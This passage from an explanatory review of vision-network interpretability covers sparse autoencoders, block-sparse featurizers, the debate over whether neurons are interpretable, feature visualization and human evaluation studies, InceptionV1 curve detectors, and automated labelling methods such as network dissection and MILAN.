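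Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or direction and nine that barely did, and chose which of two new images belonged with the strong ones. Guessing would give 50%. They were right 78.8% of the time for neurons and 83.5% for directions. Participants can sometimes answer from the class of object alone, for example when all the strong images show fish and none of the weak ones do. When Colin and colleagues matched the classes as far as they could, the scores were 76.2% for neurons and 85.1% for directions. The advantage of directions was larger in deeper layers. Zeroing a direction also lowered the network's class score more than zeroing a neuron did, except in the earliest group of layers.

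This is good evidence that people find the directions' images more alike. Colin and colleagues note that the task measures this visual coherence, not understanding. Their method also nearly guarantees some of the advantage, since they extracted each direction to capture one pattern among a neuron's strongest images. A direction draws on many neurons, so zeroing it may do more damage just because it removes more of the activation.

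Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders to extend earlier work on curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1. According to Fel and colleagues, these neurons leave gaps between the curve orientations they cover, and the autoencoder's directions fill most of those gaps. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, applied the method to layers 4a to 4e. Each of these layers runs convolutions of different sizes in parallel branches, and Bozoukov found examples of related features concentrated in the same branch. This is some evidence that the directions reflect how the network is organised.

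*Methodological disaster zone*, a critical commentary on interpretability research, describes training sparse autoencoders as more art than science and points out that they do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for finding and controlling concepts in language models. Gorton's extra curve features raise a different problem, because orientation is continuous and each new direction covers another slice of it.

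### How one scale can look like several categories

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) illustrates the problem with a helix, in which a single continuous variable determines how far along the curve the network's activations lie. A sparse autoencoder covers the helix with many directions, each active over a short stretch.

Viewed along its axis, one turn of the helix is a circle, which simplifies the arithmetic. Suppose the network represents an angle θ with two activations, cos θ and sin θ. The autoencoder has four directions, at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and only one can be active at a time. The last column of the table treats the plane as a single unit and gives the activation's length and angle.

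| Angle | Network's activations | 0° direction | 90° direction | Whole plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1.00, 0.00) | 1.00 | 0 | length 1, angle 0° |
| 20° | (0.94, 0.34) | 0.94 | 0 | length 1, angle 20° |
| 40° | (0.77, 0.64) | 0.77 | 0 | length 1, angle 40° |
| 50° | (0.64, 0.77) | 0 | 0.77 | length 1, angle 50° |
| 70° | (0.34, 0.94) | 0 | 0.94 | length 1, angle 70° |
| 90° | (0.00, 1.00) | 0 | 1.00 | length 1, angle 90° |

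Between 40° and 50°, the response along the 0° direction drops from 0.77 to zero, although the network's own activations change no more over those ten degrees than over any other ten. Someone who tested this direction with a gradual series of images would see a fairly high response suddenly drop to zero and stay there, and would probably report a category feature.

The boundary comes from the autoencoder. With eight evenly spaced directions, the boundary moves from 45° to 22.5°. If two of the original four directions can be active at once, the jump disappears, because the activation of the 0° direction declines smoothly and reaches zero at 90°. On the full helix, a third activation records the height, so the autoencoder can also separate one turn from the next and produce additional apparent categories.

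Researchers can check this easily by retraining the autoencoder with different dictionary sizes, sparsity settings and random seeds. If a boundary moves each time, it is probably an artifact of the autoencoder. A boundary that stays in the same place is more likely to come from the network, although it could also come from a gap in the images, for instance if hardly any of them show an angle near 45°.

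### Using small subspaces as units

Fel and colleagues designed the block-sparse featurizer to avoid cutting up continuous variables in this way. Its basic unit is a block, meaning a small group of directions that together span a subspace. It describes an activation vector as

x ≈ Σ z_g D_g,

where the sum runs over the few active blocks, D_g holds the directions of block g and z_g is a short list of amounts, one per direction. Ideally, training would minimise

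½‖x − Σ z_g D_g‖² + λ × (number of active blocks).

The penalty depends on how many blocks are active, not on how many directions each one uses, so an active block can vary freely inside its subspace. Finding the exact minimum takes too much computation, so two of the three versions that Fel and colleagues built keep only the k blocks whose lists z_g have the largest Euclidean norm. The third shrinks every block and drops those that reach zero.

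In each active block, the length of z_g shows how strongly the feature is present, and its position in the subspace shows which variant is present. In the table, the vector in the whole plane always has length 1, and its angle follows θ. With blocks of size one, the method is essentially a sparse autoencoder.

Fel and colleagues tested blocks on artificial data built from lines, circles, spheres and similar shapes, so they knew the correct answers. A single block recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each shape, while a single sparse-autoencoder unit recovered about 53%. Jerpelea and Ananthram ran a similar test with 128 features, half of them curved, and got 77% for blocks and 36% for single directions. The blocks still split some curved features in two. The split features varied with the random seed, and every feature was recovered whole in at least one of ten runs. A new rule for choosing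 between overlapping blocks raised the share of well-recovered features from 77% to 90%. Both tests used data that fit the method's assumptions, so they show that blocks work if networks contain such shapes, but they don't show whether networks contain them.

Fel and colleagues compared how many bits each method needs to describe a real network's activation to a fixed accuracy. Some of those bits identify which units are active. Picking out 10 active blocks from 1,000 takes about 78 bits. If each block contains three directions, picking out the same number of directions individually, 30 from 3,000, takes about 239. Blocks help only if their directions are useful together. Otherwise, the description includes unnecessary numbers and leaves a larger error. On DINOv3, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every setting tried, and blocks of two to four dimensions gave the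 shortest. Even when each block could use 16 dimensions, it used about three on average.

Their most direct result concerns the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Individual neurons and sparse-autoencoder directions each respond to a narrow range of orientations, but one block stayed active for all orientations and encoded each one by the position of its activation. As a synthetic curve rotated through a full turn, the block's activation traced a loop. Any activation that depends only on orientation would do this, because the curve ends up where it started. Three simple wave patterns, repeating once, twice and three times per turn, accounted for 89% of the variation, which is more informative than the loop itself.

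Fel and colleagues conclude that the many separate curve features are an artefact of the tool. This is convincing for the sparse autoencoder's directions. But the curve neurons also divide orientation into wedges, and no interpretability tool created those neurons. Later layers of InceptionV1 receive their activations, each separately cut off at zero, so the division may affect what the network computes next even if the underlying variable is continuous.

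In DINOv3, one block varied smoothly from cabbage leaves to cauliflower florets. The length of another rose and fell with the measured brightness when Fel and colleagues rendered twelve objects under a moving sun. So even a block's length, which is meant to show whether something is present, can be graded. Blocks also did well at detecting categories. On ImageNet classes, the best single block beat the best single direction at every sparsity setting, although a block of three directions provides more numbers than one direction does. Researchers have since applied block-sparse featurizers to robot models.

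These results count against what some researchers call the strong feature hypothesis, the claim that a network's activations consist entirely of features with one direction each. If that were true, a long enough list of directions would describe the activations completely. Finding many interpretable directions supports only the weaker claim that some features are directions. A sparse autoencoder returns a list of directions whatever the network is like, as it did for the curves. The same objection applies to blocks, which would produce a list of subspaces even for a network that contained none.

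### The return to neurons

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on neurons too early. He works at Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, and had co-written *Zoom In* and the paper on block-sparse featurizers. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and attributes the apparent mess in InceptionV1 to an architecture that trained its deep layers badly and to weak tools for examining them.

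Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and the training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but he reports that 99% to 100% were in the improved version. If the original neurons were hard to interpret because of superposition, where a network has too few neurons for the properties it represents, the problem shouldn't disappear when the number of neurons and the images stay the same. Superposition could still be the explanation if the new architecture gives the network other places to hold information, leaving those neurons with fewer properties to represent.

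Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that smaller networks had coarser categories. One neuron in a smaller network covered many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for specific kinds. Superposition implies a different result, that a smaller network will pack unrelated things into the same neuron. If Cammarata's finding holds in a robot, a small encoder might have a "dog" unit while a large encoder has only units for breeds.

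*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese press account of Cammarata's essay, describes a harsher test. Cammarata cut an early layer of InceptionV1, layer 3b, from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable, but each covered a broader range of features. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced about ten detectors for curves at different angles. This is weaker evidence against superposition than it seems, because superposition suits properties that rarely occur together, and curves, circles and edges appear in almost every photograph. A better test would shrink a deep layer, where the properties are rarer.

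高 reports that Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. Fox faces, flames and the spray from a fireboat also excite it, while round things such as balls and wheels inhibit it. If Cammarata is right, its activation may represent a scale from round to pointed. But InceptionV1 replaces negative totals with zero, so later layers receive only the pointed half of that scale and can't use this neuron to distinguish a slightly round object from a very round one.

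*Zoom In* had also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, as though the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later layer uses that combination, and that the "dog" neurons respond to objects that face the camera and look symmetrical, including many cars. The early researchers took them for dog neurons partly because ImageNet contains so many dogs.

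Cammarata explains most remaining cases by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron gradually comes to respond, during training, to things related to those it already responds to. 高 gives the example of a neuron that first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers, then to other yellow things and to round things, then to dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. Each step makes sense, which explains why these things share a neuron. But the neuron still doesn't represent one property that they have in common, and no short description would let a researcher predict that it responds to broccoli.

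Studies of language models published in November 2026 suggest something similar. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also at Goodfire, zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in one model's specialised "expert" neurons, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one main role, though some were polysemantic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic examined what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

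### What would settle the dispute

The news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) collects reactions from other researchers who were less impressed by Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but thought it didn't greatly change the overall picture. He also thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

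Two replies are more specific. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test of zeroing weak activations on 23 language models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, from 37.9% down to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but the largest Gemma model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Readable neurons would not help much if explaining one output took tens of thousands of them. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that how easy a network is to interpret depends on the data researchers use. A neuron that looks easy to interpret on ImageNet photographs may look less so on images from a robot's camera at night.

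Findings on the sparse autoencoder also conflict. 高 reports that in Cammarata's tests its directions responded several times more broadly than the original neurons, whereas Colin and colleagues found directions easier to interpret. The studies used different networks and methods. Colin and colleagues judged a unit mostly by the images that activated it most strongly, while a measure of breadth also depends on weaker responses. A unit can therefore have very uniform top images and still respond weakly to many other things.

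For the cat-and-car neuron, new images would help more than further inspection of the old ones. Almost any collection of pictures has some shape in common, so "V shape" is only convincing if it predicts responses to images nobody used to choose the description. If the description is right, a folded napkin or two crossed sticks should excite the neuron, and a cat's face edited to have a round outline should not. If the round cat still excites it and the napkin doesn't, the older reading was better.

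Tracing how the signal reaches the neuron would provide separate evidence. *PURE* (Dreyer, 2024) splits the responses of polysemantic neurons in ResNet networks according to which earlier parts of the network drive each one. If cats and cars excite neuron 55 through the same slanting-edge detectors, Cammarata's account gains support. If cats excite it through eye and fur detectors and cars through headlight detectors, the neuron is combining two things. Later layers offer another test. Superposition implies that some later neuron combines neuron 55 with others to recover "cat" without "car", so disturbing those other neurons should make the network confuse the two.

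Any such comparison needs a baseline. Common summary scores for sparse autoencoders often fail to distinguish learned features from patterns that also appear in a network with random weights. Researchers should therefore try the same labelling procedure on random directions and on untrained networks. If these get equally neat descriptions, the neatness comes from the labeller.

The answer may also differ between parts of one network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in a transformer's residual stream, but not in the neurons of the small networks inside its layers. The residual stream is the running vector for each token, to which every layer adds its results. The original InceptionV1 has no residual stream, but a vision transformer does, and it usually passes the final state of those vectors to a captioning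 model or a robot. Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, a researcher studying that output would still have to choose between directions and subspaces.

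## Finding the images that make a feature respond

After choosing a neuron, direction or subspace, a researcher needs to find out which images make it respond. A thorough search has three stages. The researcher first runs a large collection of photographs through the network and looks at those that activate the feature most strongly, then looks at photographs from the rest of its activation range, and finally makes artificial images that activate it. Many published descriptions of neurons are based only on the first stage.

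### The strongest photographs and all the others

To find the photographs that activate a unit most strongly, a researcher mainly has to sort them by activation. A unit in a convolutional network has an activation at every position, so the researcher first has to reduce each image's activation map to one number. Averaging the map favours images in which the pattern covers a large area, such as a lawn or a fur coat, while taking the maximum favours images with one very clear instance of it.

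Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect on the network's performance occurs on these photographs. They zeroed the neurons of ResNet-50 one at a time and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image in ImageNet's validation set. Then they added up the changes, starting with the images that activated the neuron most.

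| Images counted, strongest first | Share of all images | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 31% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 77% |

Each of the 15 strongest images matters almost nine times as much as an average one, but there are so few that together they account for about 0.25% of the effect. The measure doesn't distinguish changes that help the network from changes that harm it, and it counts many small changes that don't alter the network's answer, so it may overstate the importance of weak activations.

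Images that activate a neuron weakly can reveal something the top images don't. Neuron 136 in the last group of layers responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. Someone who looked only at the top images would call it a snow detector and would not expect a dog on a carpet to activate it. Neuron 140 responds to birds across most of its activation range, but the kind of bird varies with the strength of the activation.

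To see images from a unit's whole range of activation, a researcher can divide the range into bands and draw the same number of images at random from each. Drawing at random from the whole collection would give mostly images that barely activate the unit. The researcher should also record how many images fall in each band, because equal samples make rare, strong activations look as common as weak ones.

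### Making an image by optimisation

Photographs can't separate things that always occur together, such as the snouts and fur in the folder of dog pictures. Feature visualisation tries to get around this by building an image from nothing, so that it contains only what raises the activation. It looks for the image

x* = argmax [s(x) − λR(x)],

where s(x) is the unit's activation for image x, R(x) measures how unnatural the image is and λ sets how much that counts. Suppose a patch of static has an activation of 20 and a penalty of 15, and a drawing of a snout has an activation of 16 and a penalty of 4. With λ = 0 the static wins by 20 to 16. With λ = 0.5 the snout wins by 14 to 12.5. So the picture depends partly on a number that the researcher chose.

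*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the basic update as x ← x + η ∂s/∂x. The last term, the gradient, records how much a small change in each part of the image would raise the activation, and η is the size of the step. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, built a widely used version of the loop around this update:

1. Start with random noise.
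2. Shift the image by up to 16 pixels, enlarge or shrink it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and shift it again by up to 8 pixels, all at random.
3. Run the result through the network and read off the unit's activation.
4. Calculate the gradient, change the image slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and return to step 2. They repeated this 2,560 times.

Without constraints, the loop produces an image full of fine noise that activates the unit strongly but resembles nothing recognizable. Layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring ones contribute to this noise by leaving checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Every method of reducing the noise also affects what the image shows.

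| Constraint | What it prevents | Bias it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the image, or penalise differences between neighbouring pixels | Fine noise | Real edges become weaker too |
| Shift, resize and rotate the image before each step | Patterns that work only at one exact position | Favours patterns that survive small movements |
| Adjust wave patterns and uncorrelated colours instead of pixels | Fine detail taking over the search | May steer the search towards some solutions and away from others |
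| Allow only images that a trained image generator can make | Images that look like nothing in the world | Details may come from the generator and not from the unit |
| Make several images at once and reward them for differing | Seeing only one of the things the unit responds to | Unrelated details, such as stray eyes, can appear |

A single optimised image for neuron 143 in layer 4a of InceptionV1 showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron responded to the top of a dog's head. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert corrected this mistake by applying the last constraint in the table and generating several different images. Some had no eyes and one had upward curves, but all had fur texture. The photographs that activated the neuron also pointed to fur, and they included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

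*Probing the Probes* (2025) applies the same recipe to directions that stand for concepts such as "cat" and "boat", and reports exaggerated but recognisable features. In *Playing with Vision Embeddings*, Jensen (2026) used a similar loop to make images from the 384 numbers that a small DINOv3 model uses to summarise a picture. An image made to match an alpine photograph had mountains, snow and a lake. Jensen's images also tend to have stronger colours and contrast than the originals, with objects misplaced or repeated. Jensen blames much of this on the method, but a viewer who didn't know that could easily conclude from the misplaced objects that DINOv3 ignores where things are.

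### A distribution instead of a single best image

An image that maximises a unit's activation may be very unlike the images that usually activate it. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore look for a whole distribution of images. They start with p(x), the probability of meeting image x among natural images, and require the average activation to reach a chosen level. Of all the distributions that meet this requirement, the one that departs least from p is

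q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x)),

where β grows with the required level. Suppose 90% of natural images give a unit an activation of 0, 9% show furry animals and give it 1, and 1% show dogs' heads and give it 3. With β = 1, the shares become 67%, 18% and 15%. With β = 2, they become 16%, 12% and 72%. Ordinary optimisation would return a dog's head and nothing else, while a sample from q also shows that other furry animals activate the unit weakly.

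To draw such samples, Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image by removing a little noise at a time. At each step they also push the image towards a higher activation. They tested this on 100 features that a variant of the sparse autoencoder had found in a convolutional DINOv3 model. Four people rated how clearly each set of four images conveyed a shared meaning, on a scale from 1 to 4. The new method averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for a recent version of ordinary optimisation and 1.95 for a method that steers a generator with text.

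The raters judged whether the pictures seemed to have something in common, not whether they could predict the unit's response to a new image. They also didn't rate sets of real photographs, the comparison that matters most given the experiments below. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for natural-looking images can hide unnatural patterns that a unit responds to.

### Do the pictures help people predict responses?

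*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) was the first study to test this for units in the middle of a network. Participants saw nine strong and nine weak examples for a unit in InceptionV1, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more strongly. Colin and colleagues later used the same task to compare neurons with directions. In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images made by the 2017 recipe and 92% of the time with photographs. With no examples, they did little better than chance. They also answered 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images.

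In a second experiment, 23 people scored 72% with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, the scores fell to 64% and 73%. Participants who knew convolutional networks did no better than the others, and units that researchers had chosen as easy to interpret were hardly easier than random ones.

The example photographs may seem to have an unfair advantage, since participants were also judging photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that they want to explain how units behave on natural images. This is reasonable, but the test can still fail to separate features that occur together. A participant who sees nine dogs and picks the new dog will be right whether the unit responds to snouts, fur or whole animals.

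Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether synthetic images isolate the cause of a unit's response in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. In one copy the patch lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. If synthetic images do isolate the cause, they should help participants more than photographs do.

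Synthetic images helped people no more than photographs did. Each condition, including one with no examples, had a separate group of 50 online participants who had passed the quality checks. People were right 60% of the time with no examples, 67% with synthetic images, and 66% to 67% with photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have scored 63%. The two lead researchers did only slightly better than the participants when they took the test. A square patch may cover part of a snout along with much of the fur, so a more precise test might show a larger benefit. But the main argument for synthetic images was that they separate causes from things that merely accompany them, and this experiment doesn't support that.

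Later work found that people's understanding of a unit is also limited to its most extreme activations. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated Borowski's task with 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. In every network, people scored higher with photographs, at around 80%, than with synthetic images. For two of the networks, the researchers then replaced the most extreme test photographs with slightly less extreme ones, from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Scores with photographs dropped sharply, and scores with synthetic images fell almost to chance. The units people found easy in the original test were not reliably the ones they understood in the harder test.

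None of the newer networks in that study was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) extends the comparison to current encoders and to features from sparse autoencoders. It tested how well people could predict where in a new image a feature would be active and describe what the feature represents. Across 13,400 responses from 377 participants, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and its relative SigLIP all did worse than networks of the same size trained on human labels. Robots often use one of these models as their vision encoder, so the images that most strongly activate a unit in a robot's encoder may be harder to interpret than the InceptionV1 examples suggest.

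### Why a maximum can mislead

An optimised image shows only what activates a unit most, so it can't distinguish two units that share a peak but respond differently to other images. For example, two units might both have a dog's head as their optimised image, with an activation of 10, and both have a minimum of 0. The first unit's activation falls to 8 for a fox, 5 for a cat and 1 for a car, while the second unit's is 0 for foxes and cats and 9 for cars.

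Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this in *Don't trust your eyes*. If we know only that a unit belongs to a neural network, finding the images that activate it most and least doesn't guarantee a better prediction of its activation for a new image than guessing the midpoint between those extremes. It doesn't even guarantee a correct answer about which extreme the activation will be closer to. The proof concerns the worst case, and trained networks may be much more predictable, since Borowski's participants scored well above chance with synthetic images.

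For this reason their experiment on an ordinary InceptionV1 is more worrying. They made an optimised image for each output class, such as "cat", and compared the activations it caused in every layer with those caused by photographs of that class. A score of 1 means the activations were as similar as those for two photographs of the same class, and 0 means they were no more similar than those for photographs of different classes. The score stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. The optimised image therefore activates the "cat" output largely without activating the combinations of units that photographs of cats activate in earlier layers.

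Some difference in the early layers is harmless, because a drawing of a cat also has different textures from a photograph. But the middle layers are supposed to respond to parts of objects, so a good picture of a cat should activate the units for ears and paws. The experiment covered only output units and one method of optimisation, so it doesn't show that visualisations of middle-layer units fail in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can change its visualisations while leaving its behaviour on photographs almost unchanged. They recommend using visualisations to suggest descriptions of a feature, and other evidence to confirm those descriptions.

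### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

*Curve Circuits* (2021) reports months of study of ten neurons in layer 3b that seemed to detect curves, each at its own angle. No other small group of units has been examined as thoroughly. Most of the detailed tests used neuron 379.

Optimisation always produced curves for these neurons, even when the team also optimised for images that differed from one another. The photographs that activated neuron 379 most strongly included many clocks, so someone who saw only those might have called it a clock detector. To find out which part of a clock mattered, the team multiplied each activation in the previous layer by the weight connecting it to the neuron. The largest contributions came from the clock's curved outline.

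Neuron 379 is active in only about 11% of cases, and strong activations are much rarer than weak ones. The strongest come from clean curves at the neuron's preferred angle. Weaker ones come from curves that are too flat, slightly rotated or broken by a corner. Values near zero come mostly from straight lines. The most negative values, which the network replaces with zero, come from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred angle.

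One member of the team then sorted over 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. When the team weighted each activation by its size and by how often it occurs, clear and imperfect curves made up 55% of the neuron's total output, leaving 45% unexplained. The team found faint curves in many of the remaining images, which could mean that the neuron detects curves the person missed. It could also mean that people who expect curves tend to find them, and labels from a single team member can't rule this out.

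Drawings avoid this problem because the angle and radius of each curve are known exactly. Simple drawings of curves activated the neurons by up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Colour, brightness and whether the shape was filled in made little difference, and the neurons responded to a wide range of radii. Angles made of two straight lines produced a weaker response, which grew as the team rounded off the corner. However, some barely visible changes in a curve altered the activation by several standard deviations.

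The team also rotated images and plotted each neuron's activation against the angle, which neuroscientists call a tuning curve. Each curve had a smooth hump around the neuron's preferred angle. As one neuron's activation fell, the activation of the neuron with the next preferred angle rose. Together, the family covered most of the circle, with a few gaps.

Finally, one member of the team built curve detectors by hand. A small program set the weights across five layers of an artificial network, following the team's account of how InceptionV1 builds curves from simpler patterns rather than copying the trained weights. According to *Curve Circuits*, the handmade neurons respond much like the trained ones across a range of radii and angles. They handle colour and texture less well, so the account is incomplete there. Still, the team would have been unlikely to build a working copy from a vague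 or mistaken idea of what the neurons do.

These findings required several kinds of image. The optimised image shows a curve but not how far the curve can turn before the activation fades. The photographs show that the neuron responds to real scenes, and only they show how often it is weakly active in ordinary scenes and what causes that activity. Testing the neuron on a bare arc determines whether it needs a clock, which the photographs leave open.

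Together the tests also show that the neuron's response is graded. Its activation measures how well a curve matches the preferred angle and shape, and it declines smoothly as the match gets worse. The top photographs alone can't show this, because they all come from the high end of the range. A category feature that sorted images into "curve at this angle" and everything else could have top photographs that look just like these.

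Drawings can also mislead. When tested with drawings, neuron 406 in layer 4a seemed to be another curve detector, except for puzzling extra responses to curves at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responds to the rims of cups and pans seen from above at a slant. Such a rim appears as a tilted circle, which contains curves at several angles, and the team had been testing the neuron with only one piece of the circle at a time.

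## Naming a feature and scoring the name

Studying ten curve detector neurons took a team months. A vision encoder has thousands of neurons, and a sparse autoencoder can add thousands of directions per layer, so most units will only ever get a name from a computer program. The program has to choose a word or phrase, such as "dog", and measure how well it fits the unit.

### Overlap with hand-drawn masks

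Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, started from photographs in which people had outlined and labelled what they saw. The outline of a dog gives a mask, which marks every pixel as dog or not dog. They merged several such collections into one with labels for 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Their method, network dissection, then has four steps:

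1. Run every photograph through the network and record the unit's activation at each position.
2. Find the threshold that only the highest 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its photograph and mark the pixels above the threshold as active.
4. For each label, compare the active pixels M with the labelled pixels L across all the photographs:

IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

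IoU stands for intersection over union, the number of pixels in both groups divided by the number in at least one. The unit gets the label with the highest score, as long as the score is above 0.04.

Suppose the robot's unit is active on 1,200 pixels, people have labelled 2,000 pixels "dog", and 640 pixels are in both groups. The union is 1,200 + 2,000 − 640 = 2,560 pixels, so the score is 640 / 2,560 = 0.25. Precision is the share of active pixels that show a dog, 640 / 1,200 = 0.53. Recall is the share of dog pixels on which the unit is active, 640 / 2,000 = 0.32. Two very different units could get the same overlap score:

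| Unit | Active | Labelled "dog" | Shared | IoU | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's unit | 1,200 | 2,000 | 640 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Active only on snouts | 500 | 2,000 | 500 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Active on dogs and everything around them | 8,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

A unit can have high precision while missing most dogs, or high recall while responding to many other things. IoU falls with either kind of error but doesn't show which occurred. The fixed threshold also limits the score. If dogs fill 5% of all pixels and the unit counts as active on 0.5%, IoU can't exceed 0.1 even when every active pixel is on a dog. Because the threshold discards the strength of the activation, a graded unit and a category unit with the same active pixels get the same name and score. A unit that is active beside, rather than on, the object it depends on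 will score badly even with the right name.

Bau and colleagues asked people whether each unit's name matched the highlighted patches in 15 images that strongly activated the unit. In AlexNet, an early convolutional network, the raters accepted 37% of the names in the first layer and 71% in the fifth, compared with 82% and 91% for descriptions written by people. These figures cover only units that raters had already found interpretable.

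The names are not arbitrary, though. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 neurons of AlexNet's fifth layer with 256 random directions at right angles to one another, which together carry exactly the same information. The directions matched 80% fewer different labels than the neurons had.

### When the right word is missing

Network dissection named one neuron "bullring", although the neuron responds to many kinds of sports fields. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, tried to correct such mistakes by joining labels with AND, OR and NOT. Their program starts with single labels, extends the best ones in every allowed way, keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU and repeats. For the "bullring" neuron, it found a formula that listed pitches and courts but excluded football fields, and IoU rose from 0.05 to 0.17.

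Mu and Andreas applied the method to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a network trained to recognise scenes. With formulas of up to ten labels, the average IoU rose from 0.059 to 0.099. Some increase was almost inevitable, since the program can always keep a shorter formula if the longer ones are worse. They also inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination of things and 31% to at least some unrelated ones. One neuron with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" responds to vertical rails, for which the collection has no label.

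The formulas also helped Mu and Andreas predict mistakes. These neurons feed directly into the readout, so its weights show which neurons raise the score of each class. One neuron that supports "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the network's answer changed from "corridor" to "clean room". Another neuron, which supports "swimming hole", responds to water that isn't blue. When they made the water in a swimming hole blue, the answer changed to "grotto".

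Three other networks also stopped labeling the image "swimming hole" when the water turned blue, so that mistake may come from the training photographs they share. None of the three labeled the corridor with the igloo a clean room, which makes it more likely that this mistake depends on the particular neuron rather than on a general resemblance between igloos and clean rooms. But a few handmade examples don't show how often such predictions succeed, and pasting in an igloo changes the activations of many neurons at once.

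*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) replaces the hand-drawn masks with masks from a model that can outline whatever a user names. A researcher could then add "vertical rails" to the list, but would still have to think of it, and the model may outline the wrong pixels.

Adding more yes-or-no labels to the list doesn't help with units that track a quantity, because combining yes-or-no labels only gives another yes-or-no label. Suppose a unit's activation rises smoothly as surfaces get closer to the camera. The nearest surface in many photographs is the floor, so the program may name the unit "floor" and give that name a fairly high score. If the list contains only categories, every name will be a category, so the names are no evidence that the network's features are categories. To find graded features, researchers have to add quantities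 such as distance and brightness to the list and compare them with the unit's activation without applying a threshold.

### Descriptions in words

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) described features without using a fixed list in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*. Their program, MILAN, takes the 15 images that activate a unit most, with the active regions marked, and writes a phrase describing what the regions have in common. They trained it on 20,000 units, each described by three people.

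People often describe such regions accurately but too vaguely. MILAN therefore looks for the description d with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d),

where p(d | E) is the probability that a person would use d for these regions, p(d) is the probability that they would use it for any unit at all, and λ is 0.2. Suppose "text" has probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, while "text on screens" has 0.15 and 0.001. With natural logarithms, "text" gets −1.61 + 0.46 = −1.15 and "text on screens" gets −1.90 + 1.38 = −0.52, so the more specific phrase wins.

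MILAN described one neuron as "grass around animals", and the neuron is inactive for grass without animals nearby. MILAN also made mistakes, such as calling brass instruments noodle dishes. On networks left out of its training, its descriptions were closer to people's than network dissection's names were. However, those people had seen the same 15 images as MILAN, so the agreement shows that MILAN describes pictures much as people do, but both could be wrong about what the neuron represents.

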